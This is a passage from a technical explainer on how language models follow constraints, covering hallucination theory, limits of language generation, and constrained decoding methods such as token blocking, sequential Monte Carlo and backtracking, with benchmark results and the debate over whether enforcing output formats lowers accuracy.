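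How many rules a model can handle depends heavily on the rules and the model. In Vasileva's benchmark, which mixes 36 types of constraint, the strongest of 15 models fell below 50% at only seven constraints, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer. Asking for a plan before the answer made no difference, and letting models correct themselves or try five times helped them handle only one or two more constraints. Harada and colleagues, however, found that reasoning models followed more instructions than comparable models, and that DeepSeek-R1 went through the instructions one by one as it reasoned. Training a model to reason may therefore help more than telling an ordinary model to plan. In *LIFT* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano both scored near 1 under the lightest load. Under the heaviest, GPT-5.5 stayed above 0.7 while GPT-5 nano fell to between 0.2 and 0.5. Better models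 will presumably raise these limits, as they have on IFBench.

### When a trained model has to make errors

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their paper, keeps the same theorem, in which the generation error rate is at least twice the sorting error rate, minus the ratio of correct to erroneous texts, minus δ. For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The sorting rule accepts only texts with a probability above 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. Half of the statements in the sorting test are correct, so the sorting error rate is 1/2, and δ is zero because the rule accepts nothing. The generation error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate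 is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

If the model always answers "I don't know" and this counts as correct, the sorting rule accepts only this answer. The model gives it a probability of 1, and the training texts, which all state the birthday, give it 0, so δ is 1. The right-hand side is then slightly below zero, so the inequality still holds but no longer requires any errors.

The argument therefore depends on whether δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave the accepted texts too little total probability, scaling those probabilities up would reduce the loss, and training makes such improvements. Nothing comparable keeps δ small in later training, and the researchers say a finished model should have a large δ, because it should decline to answer where a pretrained one would guess. Their theorem explains why a freshly pretrained model invents facts, but not why finished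 products still do.

They blame this on the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. To test a remedy, they had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

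Telling a model that it may abstain is also a soft constraint, so the model may still make up an answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5 nano made up an answer 0.5% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B did so 92% of the time. Abstaining is easier when the model is given a document to answer from. In 5,760 questions about facts missing from a supplied text, the five models Eliav tested never invented an answer. However, his test counted any refusal as correct, and with long documents some of the models also refused many questions they could have answered.

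### Validity and breadth

A program that abstains gives up some answers to avoid errors. In separate work, theorists have studied whether a program that learns from examples can avoid errors and still produce every valid text. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) builds on a game devised by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. An opponent secretly picks one language, meaning a set of valid texts, from a known and possibly infinite list, then reveals texts from it one at a time. From some point on, the program must produce only valid texts that it has not yet seen.

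Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can always succeed, even when it can never identify the language the opponent picked. But to avoid producing invalid text, their program rules out more of the valid texts as it receives more examples.

Whole numbers can stand in for texts to show why. Suppose the valid numbers are either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or only those from some floor upward. A program that only produces larger and larger positive numbers never makes an error, but it also never produces a negative number. To cover the full range, a program has to decide whether there is a floor. If the lowest example is −40, the floor might be −40, or there might be none. A program that never goes below its lowest example makes no errors, but if there is no floor, it will always leave out infinitely many valid numbers. A program that assumes there is no floor makes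 errors if there is one. More examples cannot show which assumption is right, because any finite list fits both.

Kalai and colleagues explain in the 2025 version of their paper that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid texts or miss part of the valid range. Tolerating some errors does not remove this difficulty. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every error rate and every level of coverage, there is a collection of languages for which a program can reach those levels but no stricter ones. It is still an open question exactly when a higher error rate allows more coverage.

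These results assume a worst-case opponent and unlimited time, and the strictest version of breadth requires the program to be able to produce every valid text it has not seen. Few users need that much breadth. Someone who wants one accurate description of a restaurant, for example, doesn't need a program that can write every other accurate description.

More importantly, the learner in the game sees only valid examples and cannot look anything up or test a draft. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers models with search, and the inequality holds for any system's output. But they argue that δ is small only for pretraining, and they describe a simple system that never errs. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In the number game, a program that could check whether a number such as −41 is valid before releasing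 it could cover the whole range without error, though it might have to discard a great many numbers.

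## How can invalid text be blocked while it is being generated?

Constrained decoding makes it impossible for a model to generate a forbidden token, whereas prompting and training can only make one unlikely. At each step, before a token is drawn at random, a small program identifies the tokens that would break a formal rule and sets their probabilities to zero. Developers use this method mostly for output that other software has to read, such as database queries, computer code and JSON, a common text format for data.

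### The algorithm

Each step of generation now has four parts:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
2. A checker finds the tokens that keep the text completable, meaning that at least one valid text begins with the text so far followed by that token.
3. The software sets all other probabilities to zero and divides the remaining ones by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
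4. The software draws a token and adds it to the text. It stops when it draws the end marker, which the checker allows only if the text is complete.

If p(v | x) is the model's probability for token v after the text x, blocking draws v with probability

q(v | x) = p(v | x) ÷ S(x)

where S(x) is the total probability of all the allowed tokens at that step. The checker is a prefix verifier, a program that decides whether an unfinished text can still become a valid one.

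The simplest prefix verifier is a finite automaton, a list of states with rules for moving between them. For example, a schema (a formal description of an output's fields and value types) might require a single field, a four-digit year that starts with 1 or 2, as in `{"year": 1932}`. The table shows the automaton for this schema, with the fixed opening characters in one row to save space.

| State | Text so far | What may come next |
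|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | `{"year": ` |
| 1 | The opening | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | One digit of the year | Any digit |
| 3 | Two digits | Any digit |
| 4 | Three digits | Any digit |
| 5 | Four digits | `}` |
| 6 | The closing brace | The end marker |

Suppose the prompt asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The output must start with `{"year": `, whatever probability the model gives it. In state 1, say the model gives 0.5 to the token "19", 0.1 to "1", 0.3 to "about" and 0.1 to a quotation mark. The checker runs each token through the automaton one character at a time. "19" leads to state 3 and "1" leads to state 2, but the automaton has no valid path for the other two, so the checker blocks them. The allowed tokens' probabilities add up to 0.6, so "19" rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 and "1" to 0.17.

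If the software draws "19", the model might next assign probabilities of 0.7 to "32", 0.2 to "23" and 0.1 to "30s". The checker blocks "30s", which leaves 1932, the correct year, with 0.78 and 1923 with 0.22. Every output now has the right form, but the chance of the wrong year has risen from 0.2 to 0.22.

### Why tokens and grammar symbols do not line up

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of brackets that can be nested with no limit on depth, as in JSON, where lists can contain other lists. For such formats, engineers use a context-free grammar, a set of rules in which a symbol can expand into a pattern containing the same symbol. The program that applies the grammar, called a parser, keeps a stack of the brackets and clauses that are still open.

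The rules of a grammar refer to symbols such as "number", "name" and "closing brace". Tokens are different units, because developers choose a vocabulary that splits ordinary text into few pieces. One token may contain three symbols, such as a closing quotation mark, a closing brace and a comma. Another may contain only part of a symbol, such as "19" when more digits could follow. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) work out in advance which sequences of symbols each token could begin. Their checker still wrongly rejected a few valid texts, partly because some vocabularies split one unusual character across several tokens.

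The mismatch also affects text that the schema requires, such as `{"year": `. The software can insert this text without having the model generate it, but the same characters can be split into tokens in several ways. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) explains that the choice of split changes the probabilities the model gives to later tokens.

### Dead ends

A dead end is an unfinished text that has broken no rule yet but has no valid completion. The $100 budget in the previous section reached one after $40, $30 and $15, because that left only $15 for the fourth item, which had to get at least $20. A checker that only tests whether the running total is below $100 would allow the $15 for the third item, while one that tests whether the text can still be completed would block it and allow at most $10.

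Even a perfect test of this kind can fail when the length of the text is limited. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a model can keep opening braces, each allowed because enough closing braces could still follow, until the software reaches its token limit and stops. They tested function calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program, with a limit of 128 tokens. Under ordinary blocking, about 5% of the JSON outputs were invalid. To fix this, they calculated which states of the automaton could still reach the end in the number of tokens left, and blocked any token that led to a different state. This made every output valid.

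Checkers can also be faulty. According to Li and colleagues, the SynCode engine saves time by checking only the first two grammar symbols in each token, so it lets some invalid tokens through. Its grammar for SQL, the standard language for database queries, also left out the NOT operator in some expressions, which made some correct queries impossible to write. Another engine, Formatron, wrongly rejected about a third of their SQL samples because it did not accept renamed columns.

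### What a grammar can express

Grammars work well for enforcing the form of a text and restricting names to an allowed list. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) describes automata that store up to 10,000 names as a tree, in which names with the same beginning share a branch. A shop could use one to ensure that a model mentions only products in its catalogue, although the model could still recommend the wrong product.

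Requirements that relate distant parts of a text are harder to enforce. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) used an SQL grammar that ensured every column name existed in some table of the database. The grammar could not ensure that the column belonged to the table being queried, so they wrote a separate check for that.

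A deterministic automaton needs a separate state for every situation it must distinguish, and the number of situations can grow very quickly. Dang and colleagues give the example of a function with inputs x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, where a call must include at least one matching pair. By the time the y's begin, the automaton's state must record which x's have appeared, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several paths at once, so each pair can have its own path and the automaton's size grows only in proportion to n.

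The same limit applies to mathematics. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) built a 21-state automaton for 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. It enforces the layout and the numbers already filled in, but not the rules for rows, columns and boxes, which would need an exponentially larger automaton. Countdown, a game in which players combine three given numbers to reach a target, has so few possible calculations that an automaton could allow only the ones that work.

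A grammar cannot check whether a statement is true because it tests only the text. A designer could write a grammar that accepts only 1932 as the year the bridge opened, but then the designer, not the model, would be supplying the answer.

### What the checking costs

Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and Google's Gemma 3 has about 262,000. Testing each one separately at every step would be very slow, so engines do much of the work in advance. XGrammar, a widely used engine, sorts the tokens for each state into those that are always valid, those that are never valid and those whose validity depends on the stack. It then has to test only the last group during generation. Li and colleagues' method, Parser Stack Classification, also works out in advance which stacks make each token valid, so it only has to examine the current stack once per step. They measured how long several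 engines took to find the allowed tokens for Llama 3:

| Engine | Java | SQL | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 ms | 325 ms | 26 ms |
| LLGuidance | 1.4 ms | 0.8 ms | 0.07 ms |
| Parser Stack Classification | 0.002 ms | 0.003 ms | 0.002 ms |

For comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 1.7 ms per token in Dang and colleagues' tests while writing 16 texts at once on a fast chip. But Parser Stack Classification needs much more preparation. Preparation took 28 seconds for an average JSON schema, and 78 minutes and about 255 GB of memory for SQL. Each programming language needs this preparation only once per vocabulary, and other people can reuse the result.

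Preparation time matters more when every request comes with its own grammar. An AI agent may have access to hundreds of tools, each with its own schema, and the set can change between requests. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses the parts that grammars share and delays some of the work until the model reaches the relevant state. This cut preparation time from over 1,000 ms to about 10 ms, and the whole system ran within 6% of its unconstrained speed.

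Other recent measurements are similar. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, in which a JSON constraint slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, though the researchers had predicted at least two. A constraint can even save time, because the model need not run for text that the schema already determines. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), generating six JSON outputs took 226 runs of the model instead of 343.

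### Why blocking distorts the distribution

Plain blocking now takes little compute, but it changes the relative probabilities of valid texts. Ideally, the model would sample from the exact conditional distribution, which is its own distribution restricted to valid texts, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A valid text that was twice as likely as another would then stay twice as likely under the constraint.

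Dang and colleagues illustrate the problem using three-bit strings. A model generates three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the string must contain exactly one 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100. The model gives each a probability of 1/8, so the exact conditional distribution gives each 1/3.

Under blocking, the first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, because a valid string can start with either. If it is 1, the other two bits must be 0, so 100 appears half the time. If it is 0, the second bit can still be 0 or 1, so 001 and 010 each appear a quarter of the time.

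The general formula comes from multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps. Write Sₜ for the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. Blocking divides the model's probability by Sₜ at each step, so a whole text x has probability

q(x) = p(x) ÷ (S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ)

The exact conditional distribution divides only once, by the total probability Z of all valid texts. Z is also the acceptance probability, the chance that an unconstrained draft is valid. Combining the two gives

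exact probability of x = p(x) ÷ Z = q(x) × (S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ) ÷ Z

Z is the same for every text, so the product of the S's is the weight that corrects the distortion. Here Z is 3/8, and the numbers are as follows.

| String | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | Blocking, q | Weight | q × weight ÷ Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

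Blocking produces too many texts like 100, where the checker removed a lot of probability along the way. To avoid this, the software would need to calculate how likely the model is to finish validly after each token, not just check whether it could. After a first bit of 0, half of the model's continuations are valid. After a 1, only a quarter are, so the first bit should be 0 twice as often as 1. For a real model, this calculation would require summing over more continuations than any computer could go through.

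*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A programmer wants to find the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the Python library PyTorch. The model assigns a probability of 57% to the function `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version, 19% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which exists but does something else.

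With blocking, the model most often starts with "matrix", which the checker allows because some valid names begin that way. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of more than 99%. The checker blocks "rank", and most of the probability goes to "power". The wrong function now appears 58% of the time and the right one 20%. In the exact conditional distribution, the right function would be almost 100 times as likely as the wrong one.

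### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling, which generates whole drafts until one is valid, gives the exact conditional distribution. The three-bit example needs an average of 8/3 drafts, but for a complicated schema the model might need thousands. Loula and colleagues instead use sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several texts side by side and copies or drops them as it goes. It starts with N empty texts of equal weight and repeats three steps:

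1. **Extend.** Add a token to each unfinished text, using ordinary blocking.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply the weight of each text by S for that step. If there is a further check that is too slow to run on every possible token, run it on the text and adjust the weight accordingly.
3. **Resample.** Draw N texts from the current ones, with repeats, in proportion to their weights. Then make the weights equal again.

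Suppose four three-bit strings are being generated, and two have started with 0 and two with 1. At the second bit, the checker blocks half of the probability for the strings that start with 1, so their weights drop to 1/2 while the other two stay at 1. The weights add up to 3, so a resampled string starts with 1 a third of the time, which is the correct rate. The method is approximate because chance has a large effect when N, the number of texts, is small, and a single text gets no correction. The results approach the exact conditional distribution as N grows.

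Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with ten texts at a time. They used models from the Llama 3 family, with 70 billion parameters for the Python task and 8 billion for the others. The scores are accuracies, except for the molecules, which are scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they resemble drugs.

| Task | Model alone | Blocking | Blocking and reweighting | All steps and slow checks |
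|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a robot's goal in a planning language | 6% | 9% | 8% | 42% |
| Python for data science | 21% | – | – | 41% |
| SQL queries | 53% | 56% | 60% | 62% |
| Designing molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

The Python task used no grammar because the model already wrote grammatical Python. Its slow check ran the unfinished program on a test case and looked for crashes. Reweighting, which corrects the distortion, helped a little with SQL and molecules but not with planning. Most of the improvement came from the slow checks and from resampling, so these results are stronger evidence that extra checks help than that distortion does harm. The researchers suggest that the distortion may be milder in code than in ordinary language.

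The method has to generate N texts to return one, though a modern chip can process them together. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 ms per token, because most had to run only at the end of a line or clause.

Sequential Monte Carlo can also control ordinary prose, for which no one has a grammar complete enough to block tokens reliably. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) used it to generate sentences with a given structure, such as that of "There is always a chance". At each word, a second neural network scored how well the sentence fitted that structure. The method raised the structural match of sentences from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, from 12 to about 93 out of 100, with no loss of fluency.

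*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making a chatbot for English learners use specific constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". The method quickly checks for cues like the word "enjoy" while the model is writing, then runs one full grammatical analysis when the text is finished. With this method, a model with half a billion parameters used the required construction 98% of the time, up from 58%. In earlier work, a prompted model 140 times larger reached 96%, even with a step that checked and regenerated its answers. A language model judged the outputs for the 98% figure, so some of the remaining 2% may reflect disagreement about what counts as using the construction.

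### Looking ahead

Sequential Monte Carlo needs fewer texts if it draws better tokens. One way to improve the tokens is Dang and colleagues' method of blocking them when too little room is left. It slowed generation by a factor of 1.10, compared with 1.08 for ordinary blocking.

Their second method also estimates how likely a valid ending is. They trained a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model. It is simple enough for a computer to add up the probabilities of all its valid continuations, even though there are far too many to list. The software then favours tokens after which this total is high. If the imitation were perfect, the three-bit strings would each appear a third of the time.

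This method slowed generation by a factor of 3.1 to 10.2, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, and training took a few hours on one chip. The gains in accuracy were modest. On SQL queries with eight texts at a time, ordinary blocking scored 67.2%, the method that only tracks the remaining room scored 69.0%, and the hidden Markov model method scored 69.1%. With one text at a time, the hidden Markov model method scored 56.2%, below ordinary blocking at 59.8%, because there was no resampling to correct the imitation's errors. For this task, tracking only the remaining room seems the better choice because it needs less computation.

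### Going back

When the checker blocks a token, AdapTrack can go back and change earlier ones, much as a person who had typed "matrix_" would delete it after remembering that `matrix_rank` was gone. It first recalculates how probable the earlier tokens should have been, now that some of their continuations are known to be invalid. In the PyTorch example, the probability of starting with "matrix" drops from 60% to 0.55%. AdapTrack then keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55 ÷ 60, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and draws a different first token. If the checker blocks only a little probability, the recalculation changes little and AdapTrack usually carries on.

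*AdapTrack* proves that the output is always valid and that the texts the software has explored keep their relative probabilities. The software treats continuations it has not explored as valid, so the distribution may still be somewhat inaccurate.

The researchers tested AdapTrack on functions that had been renamed in TensorFlow, a Python library. Qwen2.5 Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave the right name 7% of the time without constraints, 18% with blocking and 55% with AdapTrack. They had chosen these functions to bring out the problem. On real GitHub code that used the same functions, AdapTrack raised the score from 36% to 49%, and on HumanEval, a general programming test, from 64% to 69%. AdapTrack ran the model about 20% more often than blocking when the old names were still valid and about 60% more often when they were not. Limiting it to going back at most eight tokens kept nearly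 all of the benefit.

### Models that do not write left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In each round it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and blanks out the rest. It draws each token in a round independently, so checking each position separately does not rule out invalid combinations. Dang and Ermon's example is a real number of two characters. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a decimal point is acceptable in either position, but two independent draws can produce "..".

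One method combines the model's predictions for all positions with an automaton that accepts only valid text. Working backwards from the end, it calculates the total probability of all valid endings from each state and position. It then draws a path through the automaton, using those totals to weight each step. Suppose a two-character text can be anything except "..", and the model gives "1" and "." equal probability in both positions. Drawing each character independently would produce ".." a quarter of the time, whereas this method would produce "11", "1." and ".1" a third of the time each.

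This calculation is feasible because the predictions within a round are independent of each other. It gives the exact conditional distribution for each round if the automaton is deterministic, meaning it can follow only one path for a given text. Over several rounds, the output can still differ from the exact conditional distribution of the whole process, which is too hard to calculate.

Working through the positions one by one more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon therefore split the text in half repeatedly and handled the pieces in parallel, which reduced the extra time to 4%. The table gives their results for Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, when it always chose the most probable tokens. With the constraint, every output was valid.

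| Task | Valid without constraint | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 87% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Function calls in Python style | 36% | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 38% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| Countdown | 54% | 53.6% | 100% |
| SQL queries | 72% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| School mathematics | 80% | 39.9% | 40.2% |

The model could evidently choose the right functions to call but often could not write the calls in Python style, which the constraint enforced. In Countdown, the automaton allowed only correct solutions, so a perfect score was certain. For SQL, the constraint made the other 28% of the queries valid, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points because most of those queries were still wrong.

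Dang and Ermon's method does not cover context-free grammars, so it cannot handle nesting of unlimited depth. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) handles these grammars by proposing tokens and then checking that the unfinished text can still become valid. It added 9% to the time that LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model, took to write C++. But according to Dang and Ermon, such methods cannot guarantee a valid text within a fixed number of attempts, because the checker may reject nearly every proposal.

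## Does forcing a valid form make the content worse?

In most tests so far, constraints raised accuracy or left it about the same. But some researchers have measured large losses, where every output is valid but more of the answers are wrong. Researchers disagree about whether these losses come from blocking tokens or from something else that changes at the same time, such as the prompt or how much room the model has to work through the problem.

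### How the dispute began

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, had five language models answer questions in ordinary prose or in a format such as JSON. On problems that need several steps of reasoning, the models usually did worse in the required format. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diseases, the format often helped, perhaps because it ruled out answers not on the list.

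The researchers later added GPT-4o mini, for which OpenAI offered two ways to enforce the output format. JSON mode guarantees only that the output is valid JSON, while a strict schema also guarantees which fields it contains.

| Reasoning task | Prose | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Strict schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
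| Joining the last letters of words | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

Scores with the strict schema were within three points of scores with prose on every task, and changing the wording of the prompt shifted scores by about as much. At least one of the larger losses came from the order of the fields. On the last-letters task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so its reasoning came too late to improve the answer.

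In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the company .txt, Kurt objected that the prose and JSON prompts were not equivalent. The company has an interest in the matter because it makes tools for structured output, but a later experiment gave the objection some support.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effects of requesting a format and of blocking separately. Six open models answered freely, then with a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, then with the same prompt and blocking. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6.

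Asking for a format also made prose worse, even though nothing enforced it. When the prompt asked Qwen3-32B to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, a language model judge scored the writing 49.9 out of 100, compared with 56.7 without the request. Removing the markup before judging did not restore the score, so the symbols alone did not explain the drop. When Qwen wrote freely first and added the LaTeX in a second step, it scored 56.2.

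### What blocking cannot lower

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, went further and proved that blocking by itself does no harm under certain conditions. Take a correct answer x that the constraint allows, and keep the prompt and any reasoning before the answer the same. With Sₜ again standing for the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t,

probability of x with blocking = p(x) ÷ (S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ) ≥ p(x)

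Each S is at most one, so their product is too, and dividing by it cannot lower the probability of x. It rises if the checker blocks anything the model might have written on the way to x. The same is true of every wrong answer that the constraint allows, so the proof does not show that a valid answer is more likely to be right than it would be without the constraint.

Accuracy can still fall sharply if the constraint removes the reasoning. Suppose a model shows its working 90% of the time and is then right in 80% of cases. The rest of the time it answers immediately and is right in 30%. A person reading its answers would find 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of them correct. A schema with only an answer field prevents the model from showing its working, so accuracy falls to 30%. But without the constraint, only the immediate answers fit the schema, so the share of outputs that are both valid and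 correct rises from 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% to 30%. Whether the schema helps depends on whether anyone could have used the invalid outputs.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of constraint on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt with and without blocking. A format constraint fixes only the shape of the output. Their "validity constraint" adds a known fact about the answer, such as that it has four letters. A reasoning constraint dictates part of the working, such as the opening words "Let's think step by step".

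The largest gain they highlight, 17.4 points, came from a validity constraint. Llama 3 8B had to join the last letters of four names, reasoning freely and then giving its answer in JSON. Its accuracy was 53.6% with or without the format constraint, and 71.0% when the answer had to have four letters. For "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", one model listed o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya". With the four-letter rule, it answered "oyaa".

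Format constraints made little difference when a model already followed the format. The paper reports some large gains from enforcing JSON, such as Gemma 2 9B going from 0% to 86.7% on school mathematics, but these depend on strict scoring that counted JSON inside Markdown code marks as a failure, though many programs would accept it. Reasoning constraints gave mixed results. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the fixed opening raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%.

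### Valid but wrong

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reported a much less favourable result for models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 simple problems, first with a prompt that asked for JSON and then with a schema that enforced it. With the schema, validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, but answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. These false acceptances, wrong texts that pass a check, are worse than broken JSON in one respect, because nothing in their format would make the receiving program reject them.

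Answer accuracy here includes correct answers in malformed JSON, and Nguyen and colleagues' inequality does not cover those answers. The last two columns of the table count only answers that were both valid and correct.

| Task | Correct in any form: requested | Correct in any form: enforced | Valid and correct: requested | Valid and correct: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tasks | 19.7% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
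| Two-step arithmetic | 32.2% | 5.3% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| True-or-false logic | 36.8% | 33.3% | 27.2% | 33.3% |
| Tracking who holds a key | 29.0% | 16.5% | 29.0% | 16.5% |

The arithmetic row resembles the example of the model that loses its working. Before enforcement, nearly all of the correct answers were in a form the schema did not allow. Enforcing the schema eliminated most of those answers, though usable answers still rose slightly. The key-tracking row is harder to explain because 98.7% of the outputs were valid before enforcement.

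Enforcing the schema helped one of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B. When only prompted for JSON, it wrote such poor JSON that about 3% of its outputs were both valid and correct, by calculation from Ray's figures. Enforcing the schema raised that to 18.7%. The other two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, lost 6 and 13 percentage points on the same measure. Qwen2.5-3B, which Ray tested separately, lost 15.

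The calendar task is closer to commercial use. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests to schedule a meeting and had to turn each one into a call to a calendar program. Every output was valid both with the prompt alone and with the schema enforced, but the number of correct calls fell from 183 (91.5%) with the prompt alone to 96 (48.0%) with the schema. All 104 incorrect calls under the schema had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. One call scheduled a 30-minute meeting with Leo for 180 minutes.

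### Can the proof and the calendar both be right?

If the two modes differed only in blocking, the calendar result would be nearly impossible. A correct checker never blocks a token in a valid text, so if the software always takes the most probable token, all 200 calls would come out as before. If it draws tokens at random, then by the inequality, correct calls should be at least as frequent as before. A fall from 91.5% to 48.0% in 200 requests is far too large to be chance, so either one of the proof's assumptions must have failed or something else changed between the modes.

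Lost reasoning is unlikely to be the cause. A calendar call has no field where the model could write out its reasoning, and the two modes took almost the same time, 1.63 and 1.69 seconds, so the model probably wasn't writing extra steps in one of them.

The prompts may have differed between the two modes. The prompt Ray prints gives the meeting's details and the tool's name, but not the names of the output fields. Yet in the prompt-only mode the model used exactly the required names, such as "duration_minutes" and "start_time", 200 times out of 200, so those names were presumably somewhere in its input. The paper does not say whether the input was the same in both modes. It also does not report the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, or any other sampling setting. Different settings could lower accuracy, but it is hard to see why they would affect only durations.

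The assumption that the constraint allows the correct answer could fail because of field order. The request mentions the duration first, but the schema lists it fourth, after the title, date and start time. JSON with its fields in another order is just as valid, and Ray's checks would accept it, but many blocking engines allow only the schema's order. The model might then be unable to write a correct call in its usual way, and would have to put the duration in an unfamiliar place. However, a fixed order would have moved the attendee and topic too, so it does not explain why the attendee was always right and the topic was nearly always right.

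The duration is also the only number in the schema and the only field with a minimum value, so a fault in how the engine handles numbers would fit the pattern. Ray did not repeat the calendar task on a second engine. Running the 183 correct calls from the prompt-only mode through the checker, token by token, could narrow this down. If the checker rejects them, the constraint excludes correct answers; otherwise, the prompts or the settings must have differed.

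The fall in key tracking is also unexplained. A fault in one engine is less likely in this case, because the Qwen models' overall scores with that schema were about the same on a second engine.

### The cost of improbable text

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, blame the blocking itself. When a model is about to write "The answer is" and the schema demands an opening brace, the allowed token may have almost no probability. The model then has to continue from a text that it would hardly ever have written. Reddy and colleagues measure the cumulative cost, which they call a projection tax, by adding up a penalty for each step:

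cost = average of log(1/S₁) + log(1/S₂) + … + log(1/Sₙ)

The average is over the texts that blocking produces. If the allowed tokens together have half the probability at each of ten steps, blocking makes the finished text 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely.

The formula measures how far blocking moves the output from what the model would normally produce. A large shift can reduce accuracy but doesn't always. If only 1% of a model's texts were valid but all of those were correct, blocking the invalid ones would shift the output a lot and give perfect accuracy.

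The paper's more direct evidence comes from MATH500, a set of competition problems. The schema had one field for the steps and another for the answer. The first two score columns and the last come from a test of whether the prompt or the blocking made the answers worse. The third comes from the paper's main results, where an answer counted only if it was both valid and correct.

| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt | Schema in prompt: correct in any form | Schema in prompt: valid and correct | Schema enforced |
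|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8 billion | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

The third score is nearly the same as the last. If the prompts in the two experiments were equivalent, blocking barely reduced the number of usable answers, as the inequality predicts, and the correct answers that were lost had been in a form that failed the check. Reddy and colleagues instead attribute most of the loss to blocking, because the last score is 9 to 28 points lower than the second.

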